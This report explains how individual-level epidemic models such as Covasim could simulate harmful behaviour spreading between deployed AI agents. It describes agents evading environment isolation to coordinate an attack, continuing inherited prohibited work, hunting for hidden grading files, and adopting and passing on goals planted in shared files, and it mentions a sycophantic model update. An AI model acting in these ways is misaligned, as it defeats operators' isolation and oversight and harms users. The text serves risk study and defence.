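# Using individual-level epidemic models to simulate the risks of deployed AI agents

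## How an individual-level epidemic simulation works

An individual-level epidemic model is a computer simulation of an outbreak that tracks whether each person in a population is infected, since when, and whom they meet. Epidemiologists adjust the model until its output matches recorded cases, then run it again with a countermeasure added or removed to see what changes. Some researchers now describe deployed AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools, messages or files, as the population, and a harmful instruction or strategy that one agent can pass to another as the virus. The next step would be to simulate the agents individually.

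Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that rare failures can still be dangerous in a large group. An AI agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still readily continue one that another AI agent has started. Large numbers also make a first failure likely. If AI agents go wrong once in 100,000 decisions on average, a population that makes 100,000 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. That first case, or seed, could then spread to other AI agents.

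Part of the motive is an incident in July 2026, which Russo (2026) summarises in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*. Roughly 1,200 AI agents, each in an environment meant to isolate it from the others, began using a shared store of software packages as a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside service. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as proof of an epidemic, because the agents might have found the board independently or through common inputs. Their own experiments also did not produce a self-sustaining cascade.

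*Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the word "agent". In simulation research, an agent is a unit in an artificial world that interacts with its surroundings and with other units, traditionally by fixed rules. In AI, the word usually means a system built to carry out tasks. Epidemiologists use the simulation sense, so an "agent-based model" of an outbreak need not contain any AI. *Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes a COVID-19 simulator of the same name, in which each person is a position in a set of arrays that hold age, disease state and other attributes. "Simulated individual" is a less ambiguous name for such a unit, which can represent a person or an AI agent without running a language model.

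### Disease states and the reproduction number

Many epidemic models sort individuals into four states. A susceptible individual can catch the infection. An exposed individual has caught it but cannot yet pass it on. An infectious individual can pass it on, and a recovered one no longer can. Covasim adds death as a fifth state and divides infectious individuals by their symptoms.

Wu and colleagues use the same four states but define them differently. Each state applies to a session, which is one AI agent working within one context, so the same underlying model can be infected in one session and susceptible in another. In Covasim, an exposed person is already infected and will become infectious after a delay, whereas an exposed session has only received harmful content and may still reject it. The transmission probability therefore governs the move from susceptible to exposed in Covasim,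 but the move from exposed to infected in the simulation of AI agents. Anyone who copies the epidemiologists' code without accounting for this difference will count harmless exposures as cases.

In the model for AI agents, recovery covers sessions that correct themselves and sessions that an operator quarantines or resets. A reset session can become susceptible again, as people can in epidemic models where immunity wanes. Cohen, Stuart and colleagues (2023) used such a model, a later version of Covasim, in *The changing health impact of vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic*. In their simulated South African population, a second, smaller Omicron wave peaked about six months after the first, even without a new variant.

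The reproduction number, R, is the average number of others that one infected individual infects. Iranzo and Pérez-González (2021), in *Epidemiological models and COVID-19*, derive it for the start of an outbreak as a product of three quantities:

R = infectious days × contacts per day × transmission probability per contact

Covasim's default settings make a convenient example. Each person has 20 contacts a day on average, and a contact between an infectious and a susceptible person transmits the virus with probability 0.016. That gives 0.32 infections a day. Over about 8 infectious days the total comes to 2.56, or roughly 2.6. Kerr and colleagues put R at 2.2 to 2.7 for these settings, depending on the size and age structure of the population, with cases doubling every four to six days. (Notation is a trap: they write β for the transmission probability of one contact, while Iranzo and Pérez-González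 use β for a rate that also includes the number of contacts.)

An outbreak grows if R is above 1, because each generation of cases is larger than the last, and shrinks if R is below 1. For AI agents, Wu and colleagues obtain R in the same way, by multiplying the rate at which an infected session passes material on, the time before someone or something stops it, and the probability that a recipient adopts the harmful strategy. To use invented figures, suppose an infected session hands work to four others an hour, lasts half an hour, and infects 40 percent of recipients. R is then 0.8, and one initial infected session leads on average to five infected sessions in total, including itself, because the expected total is 1/(1 − R). If detection takes a quarter of an hour longer, R rises to 1.2 and the outbreak can grow until it runs short of susceptible sessions. Nobody has yet measured the real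 contact and recovery rates, which Wu and colleagues list as work for future experiments.

A mixed population needs more than one product, because what infects one model family may not infect another. Wu and colleagues use a table that gives, for each pair of families, the number of sessions in one family that an infected session in the other infects. R is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections multiply per generation once each family's share of infections stops changing.

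Russo applies the threshold to a different population, where each individual is a proposed code change written by a coding agent. Two changes are in contact if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. From the records of 2,731 software repositories, Russo calculated how often a fault would have to cross between changes in contact for its spread to sustain itself. In thirteen repositories, which held 42.5 percent of all the changes, the required rate was less than one crossing per twenty contacts. The records show only where a fault could travel. How often faults actually cross is a free parameter in the model.

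Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R measures neither how fast something spreads nor how severe it is. An R of 2 can describe a failure that takes minutes to pass on or one that takes weeks. R can also vary for the same pathogen, because contact rates depend on how people live. In a 2017 review, estimates for measles ranged from 3.7 to 203.3. Similarly, an R measured in one company's deployment of AI agents cannot be assumed to hold for another's.

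Delamater and colleagues also distinguish the basic reproduction number, R0, which assumes everyone is susceptible, from the effective reproduction number, which falls as fewer people remain susceptible. With an R0 of 2.56 and even mixing, the effective number drops below 1 once about 61 percent of the population can no longer catch the infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the same decline in simulated workplaces and households of AI assistants, where assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others.

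### One simulated day in Covasim

Before the first day, Covasim creates a population, gives each person an age, a sex and any existing illnesses, and links people who meet. It then repeats a cycle that represents one day by default. At the start of each cycle, if the epidemic has grown large, the program adjusts how many real people each simulated person represents. It also checks whether hospital beds have run out.

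Next, the simulation updates everyone's state. An exposed person becomes infectious after a delay that varies by person and averages about four and a half days (Kerr and colleagues give 4.6 in their text and 4.5 in their parameter table). People who never develop symptoms recover about 8 days after becoming infectious. People with mild cases recover about 8 days after their first symptoms, which appear roughly a day into the infectious period, and severe cases take longer. The "8 infectious days" in the calculation of R therefore approximate a range of durations.

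The program then adds imported cases. Nobody travels into or out of Covasim's population, so the program infects a few susceptible people as if they had caught the virus elsewhere and come home. A simulation of AI agents could use this step to seed failures, including those that arise without exposure to another AI agent.

The simulation then applies countermeasures, most of which change a parameter. For instance, isolation lowers a person's transmission probability. Because this step comes before the day's transmissions, isolation that begins today reduces the number of people infected today.

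For each infectious person, the program goes through the day's contacts and calculates the probability of infecting each susceptible one. It starts from 0.016 and adjusts for the infectious person's viral load and the contact's age. Viral load is higher early in the illness and differs greatly between people. If the infectious person has twice the average viral load, the probability per contact is about 1.1 percent for a child under ten, whose relative susceptibility is 0.34, and about 4.7 percent for a person of 85, whose relative susceptibility is 1.47. Covasim can also vary the probability by setting, such as home or school. A random draw decides whether the infection happens, and if it does, the contact becomes exposed.

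Last, the program records the day's results: how many people are infected, how many are new cases, how many have died, and who infected whom. The user sets the starting value of the random number generator, and reusing that value reproduces the same epidemic exactly. Changing it gives a different epidemic from the same assumptions, so modellers run the simulation many times and report a range. Kerr and colleagues usually show the span between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

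Because the program records every infection, it can calculate R directly. One method takes everyone who became infectious on a given day and counts the people they went on to infect. This blurs the timing, because those infections may occur many days apart. Covasim's default method divides the day's new infections by the number of people currently infectious and multiplies by the average infectious period. If 1,000 infectious people cause 320 infections in a day and stay infectious for 8 days, R is 2.56.

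### What individual detail adds, and what it costs

The older alternative is the compartmental model, which tracks only how many individuals are in each state. Its simplest form has three equations, for the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Iranzo and Pérez-González stress that it needs only the population size, the number of people infected at the start, and estimates of a few parameters. But it assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

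Because of that assumption, compartmental models can't be used to study some questions. Contact tracing depends on who met whom and how many days pass before contacts are warned, and a model that holds only totals records neither. Kerr and colleagues say that compartmental models also handle superspreading badly, in which a few individuals cause most transmissions. Modellers can approximate some of these effects by adding compartments, but usually without the delays. The number of compartments also grows quickly when a model combines several strains or vaccines.

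Superspreading is easy to underestimate because R is an average and doesn't show it. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggested, from data early in the pandemic, that about 10 percent of infectious people may have caused 80 percent of transmissions. With an R of 2.5 and that much variation, about 72 percent of infected people infect nobody, and a chain that starts from one case dies out about 86 percent of the time. If everyone were equally infectious, those figures would be 8 percent and 11 percent. So a long run of single cases whose chains die out is weak evidence that R is below 1. Transmission between AI agents may be similarly uneven. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53 percent of infected assistants infected no one, and the top 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions.

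Uneven spread also makes R0 = 1 a less reliable threshold. Large outbreaks can occur even when R0 is below 1 if individuals vary enough in how many others they infect, according to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*. In *Theory versus Data*, Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007) linked an individual-level model to a population-level one so that both produced the same curve of cases, and showed that the average number of secondary infections need not mark the point at which an epidemic takes off. An R counted from chains of transmission is therefore not always interchangeable with an R derived from equations.

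The most obvious drawback of modeling individuals is the computing time, though Covasim needs only a modest amount. It simulates about 7 million person-days per second on one laptop processor core, so a year in a city of 200,000 takes around ten seconds. But the time grows with the population, unlike in a compartmental model, and fitting a model to data can take many runs. The need for information is harder to meet, because every added trait or rule brings values that somebody must measure or guess. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, a comparison of the two approaches, includes a warning that this effort may leave less room to test how much the results depend on those guesses.

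Oshinubi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Spatial Epidemiological Modeling Approaches*, examined 109 spatial studies of COVID-19. They found individual-level models in 47.7 percent and compartmental models based on ordinary differential equations in 29.4 percent. They suspect that ready-made software explains some of the difference, and they knew of no quantitative comparison that shows when the finer detail of individual-level models is necessary. The greater popularity of individual-level models therefore does not settle which kind of model to use.

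Kerr and colleagues concede that in many cases compartmental models offer "simpler, faster, and more robust results", and that many of the most influential COVID-19 models were compartmental. The case for starting with a simpler model is stronger for AI agents, because even the basic rates are unknown. A sensible first step would be to multiply the three factors of R over a range of plausible values and check whether the result is near 1. Individual detail becomes worth adding when a decision depends on particular contacts, such as which shared file to screen or which agent's memory to reset first.

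To build an individual-level epidemic simulation for AI agents, the builder first has to show that the failure passes from one agent to another, since many agents can also fail at once from a shared cause. The builder then describes the population and who can reach whom, and measures how often a contact leads to infection. Records of computer worms help the builder estimate how fast the failure can spread and what stops it. Finally, the builder fits the remaining unknown values to records of real outbreaks, reruns the same simulated outbreak with one countermeasure changed at a time, and assesses how far the results can be trusted.

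## Establishing whether a failure spreads or only repeats

An epidemic model assumes that one case causes another. If 300 AI agents delete the wrong files in the same week, the failure may not have spread between them. Each agent may have made the mistake on its own, or all of them may have received the same faulty update. If either happened, a modeller could still fit an epidemic curve to the 300 cases and estimate R, but the estimate would not measure spread. It could also lead to the wrong response, because quarantining the failed agents would not fix a faulty update.

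Four patterns can each produce a rising number of failures. In independent failure, each AI agent goes wrong on its own, at some rate per decision. In common-source failure, one shared cause makes many agents go wrong, and they pass nothing on. In transmission, the output of an infected agent infects others. In the fourth pattern, people copy a misuse technique from one another, even if the AI systems they use never interact.

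| Pattern | New cases over time | Links between cases | Effect of contact with an earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Follow the amount of use, with random scatter | None beyond chance | None |
| Common-source failure | Start when the cause arrives, stop when someone removes it | A shared version, prompt or file | None, among agents that share the cause |
| Transmission between AI agents | Can grow in generations | Every case except the seeds had contact with an earlier one | Raises the failure rate |
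| People copying a technique | Often S-shaped | Users learned the technique from earlier users | Raises the adoption rate, sometimes only after several sources |

The case curve is the easiest of these marks to obtain and the least reliable. Suppose AI agents fail once in 100,000 decisions and a company's agents make a million decisions a day. Failures then average ten a day, and on nearly every day the number falls between 4 and 17. If use grows by 10 percent a week, so do failures, which double about every seven weeks. This exponential growth resembles the start of an epidemic but involves no contagion. Dividing failures by decisions gives a flat rate, which shows that the growth comes from increased use. Even a rising rate is weak evidence of transmission, since users may have moved on to harder tasks.

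Timing helps show whether a failure is spreading if infected individuals infect others after a fairly regular delay, because the early cases then arrive in waves. AI agents may be less regular. One might read a message within seconds while another opens a file a week later, so the waves would overlap and be hard to tell apart.

Logs are more useful because an investigator can use them to check what each failing AI agent read beforehand and who wrote it. If most failing agents had read nothing from an earlier case, transmission cannot explain most of the failures, unless it happened through a channel that was not logged. But finding that agents had read something from an earlier case doesn't prove transmission, because AI agents that exchange messages also tend to run the same software on the same tasks.

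Comparing AI agents that had contact with an earlier case to those that did not can mislead if the two groups run different model versions. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 agents. Of those with contact, 900 run a new version that fails 10 percent of the time, and 100 run an old version that fails 1 percent of the time. Of those without contact, 100 run the new version and 900 the old. The agents with contact have 91 failures and the others have 19, even though contact had no effect. The difference disappears when the investigator compares only agents on the same version. An experiment is even safer. The investigator gives randomly chosen agents the output of an earlier case, gives the rest a harmless equivalent, and compares how often each group fails.

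### Common-source failures

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the failure to a bug in the program that checks such updates before release. The update went out at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, under 1 percent of all Windows machines.

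The list of which computers crashed rules out a contagious worm. The number of crashes and the time they took are not enough to do so, because an extraordinarily contagious worm that doubled every 3.4 minutes would also grow from one case to 8.5 million in 78 minutes. The computers that crashed ran version 7.11 or later of the software, were online during the 78 minutes and received the update. Mac and Linux machines did not crash, and neither did Windows machines that came online after 05:27, when a worm would have had millions of crashed computers to spread from.

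New crashes stopped once the cause was gone, but the affected computers still needed repair. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began. A chart of when each computer first crashed would therefore show a single burst, while a chart of computers out of action would show a long decline, much like people recovering from an epidemic.

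A common-source failure can also build up gradually. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The number of conversations with the new version rose as more users received it and fell as OpenAI withdrew it, without any conversation affecting another. Since many companies release software in stages, an investigator should compare the case curve with the release schedule before considering contagion.

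Comparing exposed and unexposed users can identify a common source, but only for failures that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI made such a comparison before the launch by giving the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

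Carrier files (documents, memory files or posts that hold harmful content and can infect later readers) are a borderline case. If 500 AI agents read one and fail, but none of them writes the content anywhere else, the file is a common source. Transmission begins when an infected reader copies the content to a place where others will read it. Investigators therefore need records of what each agent wrote as well as what it read.

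### The same mistake without any contact

The same unusual mistake in two AI agents is not enough to show that one passed it to the other, because language models often share mistakes without exchanging anything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent at random.

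Models often make the same error independently, so a matching error is weaker evidence of transmission. If transmission always made the recipient repeat the sender's mistake, two models that both err on Helm would always match with transmission and would match 60 percent of the time without it. A match would then be only about 1.7 times as likely with transmission, compared with three times as likely if errors were random. Arbitrary details, such as an invented file name or an odd phrase, are better evidence because AI agents are unlikely to produce the same ones independently.

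Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. So an investigator's list of what two AI agents have in common may be incomplete.

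*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent. These figures come from older models and multiple-choice tests. An AI agent that uses tools can fail in many more ways, so exact matches should be rarer. But a company that runs thousands of copies of one model should expect their failures to overlap more than those of different models would.

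Shared errors can also distort the case count. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. For the same reason, a monitoring model could miss the same failure in every agent it monitors.

In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, even though no firm influenced another. If the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, only 0.3 percent would have been rejected by all 20.

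The earlier figure of a 63 percent chance of at least one failure assumes that the 100,000 decisions are independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the average number of failures would still be one, but the chance of any failure would drop to one in 100,000. Real deployments probably lie between these extremes, so a simulation should be able to seed failures in clusters.

### Evidence that AI agents can infect one another

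Transmission requires a path for harmful content and a recipient that acts on it. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested these two conditions separately in September 2026.

RogueHandoff-20 tests recipients in 20 simulated jobs, including customer refunds, software releases and the handling of medical data. In each job, an AI agent can take one specific prohibited action or a safe alternative. A log that the agent cannot alter records its actions, so a harmful statement or a failed attempt doesn't count as harm.

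For every job, each model received a legitimate task in one condition, a direct request to do the prohibited thing in another, and unfinished unsafe work to continue in a third. The unsafe work contained the same harmful request and came from a modified version of Qwen that refused less often. Wu and colleagues used this modified model because natural failures are difficult to collect on demand. The test software presented the unsafe work as the earlier activity of the model being tested.

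| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Two further tests used a different format to pass on the unfinished work and gave similar results. For another DeepSeek service, harm rose from 60 percent after a direct request to 100 percent after exposure. For a service labelled GPT-5.5, it rose from 21 to 53 percent.

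The direct requests serve as a control for the effect of the harmful request itself. Qwen did harm in 18 of 20 jobs when asked directly, so nearly all of its 95 percent could come from the request rather than from the inherited work. For DeepSeek the inherited work clearly mattered, because in nine jobs the model did harm after exposure but not after the direct request, and the reverse never happened. A company that tests only whether its AI agents refuse harmful requests could therefore underestimate how easily they continue harmful work. For a simulated outbreak, the relevant comparison is with normal tasks, provided that what real AI agents receive from one another also includes a harmful goal.

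Epidemiologists often check whether a larger dose has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test by giving two models only part of the unsafe work. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 5 percent of jobs when it received about a quarter of the work, 20 percent at about half, 5 percent at about three quarters and 40 percent when it received all of it, so the effect did not rise steadily with the amount. DeepSeek did no harm in its 60 partial runs, but it never completed the safe alternative either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. A simulation that counted those runs as resistance or recovery would understate the risk.

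Wu and colleagues looked for paths by which a failure could spread in 14 publicly documented deployments that test AI agents on work such as coding and web browsing. The agents were supposed to work separately. In mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two environments shared a network by default. The researchers sent three fresh markers from one to the other, and all three arrived intact. Disabling the recipient's network access blocked the transfer. Another system, Harbor, gave each environment its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. In the scoring software of SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, one attempt could overwrite files from another.

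These checks show that paths exist but not that AI agents use them. The researchers ran no language models in the checks and supplied the network address themselves. They also chose the deployments deliberately, so the results give little indication of how common such paths are.

The study also does not give a natural rate of first failures. Three of the four models in the table did no harm in 20 normal tasks, but Wu and colleagues calculate with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is no higher than 13.9 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 decisions without a failure. Each model also attempted each job only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

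The most serious gap for an epidemic model is that the experiment stopped after one hop, so nobody tested whether a recipient's output would infect a third AI agent. The 40 to 95 percent figure also measures actions carried out, not strategies passed on. Because an AI agent can do harm without passing anything on, or pass on a harmful plan without acting on it, using that figure as the transmission probability would be a mistake. The results do make transmission plausible enough to simulate.

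Wu and colleagues propose a more direct experiment in which researchers would connect many AI agents, vary the network and the position of the seed, and record which session reads which material and what it then does. The analysis would have to separate transmission from independent failures and common inputs. These explanations have not yet been separated for the July 2026 incident or for DSEWiki, a public wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

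### When people copy a misuse technique

People who misuse AI can learn from one another, and an epidemic model of that process simulates individual people. But they may not adopt a technique the way they catch a virus. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough, as with most diseases and much news, and complex if it requires contact with at least two sources.

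Repeated exposure to one source differs from exposure to several sources. If each exposure to a simple contagion has a probability P of success, the chance of adoption after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. With P at 10 percent, ten exposures to the same person give a 65 percent chance. If adoption requires two sources, those ten exposures cannot cause it without exposure to a second person. The usual transmission probability per contact cannot represent this requirement, so the model needs a threshold for the number of sources instead.

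Centola and Macy offer four reasons why people might wait for more than one source. An innovation may become more worthwhile as others adopt it, more believable when several people confirm it, or more acceptable when friends take part. Emotions can also build up in a crowd. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot and test in a minute would probably spread as a simple contagion. Criminals might want several recommendations before they pay for an attack tool that could get them arrested, but that is a guess.

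Whether a contagion is simple or complex affects which connections matter. Someone who belongs to two otherwise separate online forums can carry a simple contagion from one to the other. A complex contagion generally needs several such people, so that members of the second forum hear from more than one adopter. However, according to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), long-distance links also speed up complex contagions if adoption includes some randomness. A modeller who wants to know whether removing a few well-connected users would help should try the threshold rule with and without randomness.

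Both kinds of contagion can produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone cannot show which rule applies. To tell them apart, it helps to record how many different earlier adopters each person had encountered before taking up the technique, along with the same count for people who never adopted it.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. If so, many attackers may have responded separately to the same opportunity, but they may also have copied one another. A case count alone cannot distinguish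 between these explanations.

The NCSC named six attack tools. If different groups used them at about the same time, that would fit a shared cause such as cheaper models, although people can copy a general idea without copying the tool. Martin notes that these tools are noisy and easy to detect, so organisations may also be noticing a larger share of attacks than before.

The reports also seem to disagree about timing. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found software vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Either reports lag behind attacks or the two statements refer to different things, and an epidemic curve fitted to such reports would have the same problem. To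 demonstrate copying, investigators would need to know when each group first used a tool and whether groups in contact with earlier users adopted it sooner than comparable groups without such contact.

### Choosing a model

An investigator can work through the possibilities in this order:

1. Divide the failures by the number of decisions. If the rate is steady and the cases show no clustering, multiply the rate by expected use to forecast failures. An epidemic model adds nothing.
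2. List what the failing AI agents share, such as a model version, prompt, tool or file, and when each agent received it. If failures begin with its arrival, end with its removal and spare agents without it, simulate who receives the shared item and when.
3. Among AI agents that share the same software and tasks, compare those that had contact with an earlier case with those that did not, preferably in an experiment. If contact raises the failure rate and the newly infected agents infect others in turn, use an epidemic model. It can be compartmental unless the decision depends on particular contacts.
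4. If people are passing on a misuse technique, simulate the people. Use a transmission probability per contact if one source is enough, and a threshold if adoption takes several.

Real outbreaks may combine these patterns. For example, a faulty update could cause the first hundred AI agents to fail, and those agents could then infect others. The simulation can treat the update as a source of seeds and then model transmission from them. If the modeller cannot tell from the records which of two patterns occurred, they can simulate both and look for a countermeasure that works in either case.

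## Describing the population and who is exposed to whom

To simulate an outbreak, a modeller needs a list of individuals and a description of the contacts through which one can infect another. Epidemiologists can rarely observe these contacts, so they reconstruct them from surveys and census data. Companies that run AI agents can log many contacts exactly, but each sees only its own part of the network. A harmful file can also infect an agent that reads it long after it was written.

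### How epidemiologists build a contact network

Much of what epidemiologists know about contacts comes from diaries. *Projecting social contact matrices in 152 countries* describes POLYMOD, a survey of eight European countries in 2005 and 2006, in which 7,290 people each wrote down everyone they met in one day, for a total of 97,904 contacts. For *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*, Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,238 people a day in advance so that participants could note contacts as they happened. A contact was anyone they met in person and spoke to or touched. Participants averaged 9.1 contacts a day, with children averaging 13.8 and adults 7.8.

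A diary covers only the people who fill it in, so to describe a whole city, modellers create a synthetic population, a list of invented people whose ages, households and jobs match the census. In Covasim's most detailed option, the program draws a household size, picks the age of one member and draws the others' ages from data on who lives with whom. It sends children to schools and working adults to workplaces of realistic sizes. Because nobody in a large school or company is close to everyone there, the program gives each person about 20 random contacts from that place. It adds about 20 more from the general population to represent contacts in shops, parks and public transport.

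Each of these settings is a layer of the network, and contacts are riskier in some layers than in others. Kerr and colleagues weight household, school, work and community contacts 10:2:2:1, based on time-use surveys and on studies of infections whose source was known. This makes the daily transmission probability about 5 percent for a household contact, 1 percent for a school or work contact and 0.5 percent for a community contact. A layer with a low weight can still account for much of the spread if people have many contacts in it. An infected person with two housemates and 20 community contacts would infect an average of 0.1 people a day in each of those layers. In a typical Covasim epidemic without countermeasures, households and the community each account for about 30 percent of transmissions, workplaces for 25 percent and schools for 15 percent.

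Mistry, Litvinova and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring high-resolution human mixing patterns for disease modeling*, estimated the size of each layer instead. They built synthetic populations and calculated how many contacts from each setting, added together, best matched contact diaries from seven places. The best fit was 4.11 household contacts a day, 11.41 at school, 8.07 at work and 2.79 in the community. Their results also correlated with diaries they had not used in the fitting, at 0.92 for France, 0.9 for Japan and 0.8 for Shanghai. A modeller of AI agents could likewise fit the network to logs from some deployments and check it against logs from others.

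The definition of a contact has to suit the infection. In *Relevance of social contact definitions for use in infectious disease transmission modeling*, Doran, Sheku and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 contact studies and judged that the definitions suited influenza in 77 percent of them but tuberculosis in only 6 percent. Tuberculosis spreads through shared air, so people can catch it from someone they never speak to. Similarly, counting only the messages between AI agents would miss exposures to a failure that spreads through files.

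### The layers for AI agents

AI agents have no households or schools, but they do have several distinct ways to reach one another:

| Layer | What counts as a contact | Who can log it | What the log may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | An agent receives another's message | The company that runs the messaging tool | Messages sent by another route |
| Delegated tasks | A sub-agent receives instructions, or its parent receives the result | The company that runs the parent agent | The sub-agent's own actions |
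| Shared files | An agent opens a file that another agent wrote | Whoever runs the shared workspace | Reads and writes through shell commands |
| Memory | A session loads notes from an earlier session | The software that runs the assistant | The original source of a note |
| Public posts | An agent reads another agent's post | The website logs the post, the reader's operator logs the visit | A link between the two logs |
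| People who carry files | A person passes on a file that an assistant wrote | An email or file-sharing service, if they use one | Copies made by hand |

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) shows how to turn such logs into a network. The study ran teams of up to sixteen coding agents 1,902 times and treated both agents and files as points in the network. A message links two agents, a write links an agent to a file, and a read links the file to its reader. Each link has a time and a size. The logs capture every message sent with the messaging tool and every use of the file tools, but opening a file with a shell command creates no link, so the network slightly undercounts file contacts.

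A simulation can't safely assume that agents mix evenly, because in these experiments the pattern of contact depended on the task. When each agent held part of a shared specification, nearly every agent messaged nearly every other. On a sixteen-step task with one step per agent, agents averaged 0.28 direct-message partners out of a possible fifteen. The least useful agents could also be the best connected. When eight agents shared a specification with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62 percent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Repeating one configuration with the same model gave two incompatible growth rates for messaging, so a network from a single run is not a safe basis for a simulation.

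Design documents are also an unsafe basis for working out who is exposed to whom. In four fifths of 244 further runs, agents looked for hidden grading files that no prompt had mentioned. Wu and colleagues found unintended channels between supposedly separate environments. Together, these findings suggest that the modeller should start from what agents actually opened.

When a main agent delegates work, anyone who reads only its log can miss most of the activity. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software for analysing long agent logs and applies it to one AI research task. The main agent started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89 percent of the run's 13 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The software can sort sub-agents by role, but it relies on the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. The researchers'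 custom tool for tracing which agents accessed which shared files is more useful for building a contact network.

Networks that cross company boundaries are harder to observe. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) maps 626 deployed agents using metadata from the Pilot Protocol, a networking system for AI agents. The average agent had about 6.3 trust links, and the best connected had 39. The largest connected group held 412 agents, or 65.8 percent, so a failure that started with one agent and travelled only along these links could reach at most 412 agents. But a trust link does not show whether two agents communicate, how often they do, or what they exchange.

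Whatever the source, the modeller should keep the time of each event and the version of each file. Covasim replaces people's changing contacts with a daily average, which works acceptably for a virus that people carry for a week. The order of events matters more with files. If Ben's assistant reads a report on Monday and Ana's infected assistant edits it on Tuesday, Ben's assistant has not been exposed. A network that records only that both used the report would allow Ana's assistant to infect Ben's, which could not have happened.

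### Assistants connected only by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, a study from September 2026, tests the layer with the poorest records, in which people carry files between assistants. The researchers built 36 simulated settings, half in workplaces such as customer support and half in personal life, such as a household or a group of friends. Each setting had 3 to 12 people and ran for 10 to 20 time steps. Every person had an assistant with its own private memory. The assistants could not communicate with each other, and they read, wrote and edited files only when their users asked.

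Each run began with one harmful file containing a goal and instructions to remember the goal and pass it on. The goals ranged from a false belief about the user's favourite drink to running an attacker's software. An assistant that read the file might save the goal and instructions to memory and later write them into an unrelated file for someone else. The researchers developed the instructions on separate test settings and then left them unchanged. They ran each of the 36 settings twice with each of four models, and all assistants in a run used the same model.

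| Model | Assistants that held the goal | Assistants that could also pass it on | Adopted the goal after reading an infected file | Runs that reached hop 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 69% | 80 / 57 / 40 / 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 76% | 78 / 67 / 61 / 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 94% | 99 / 92 / 88 / 61% |
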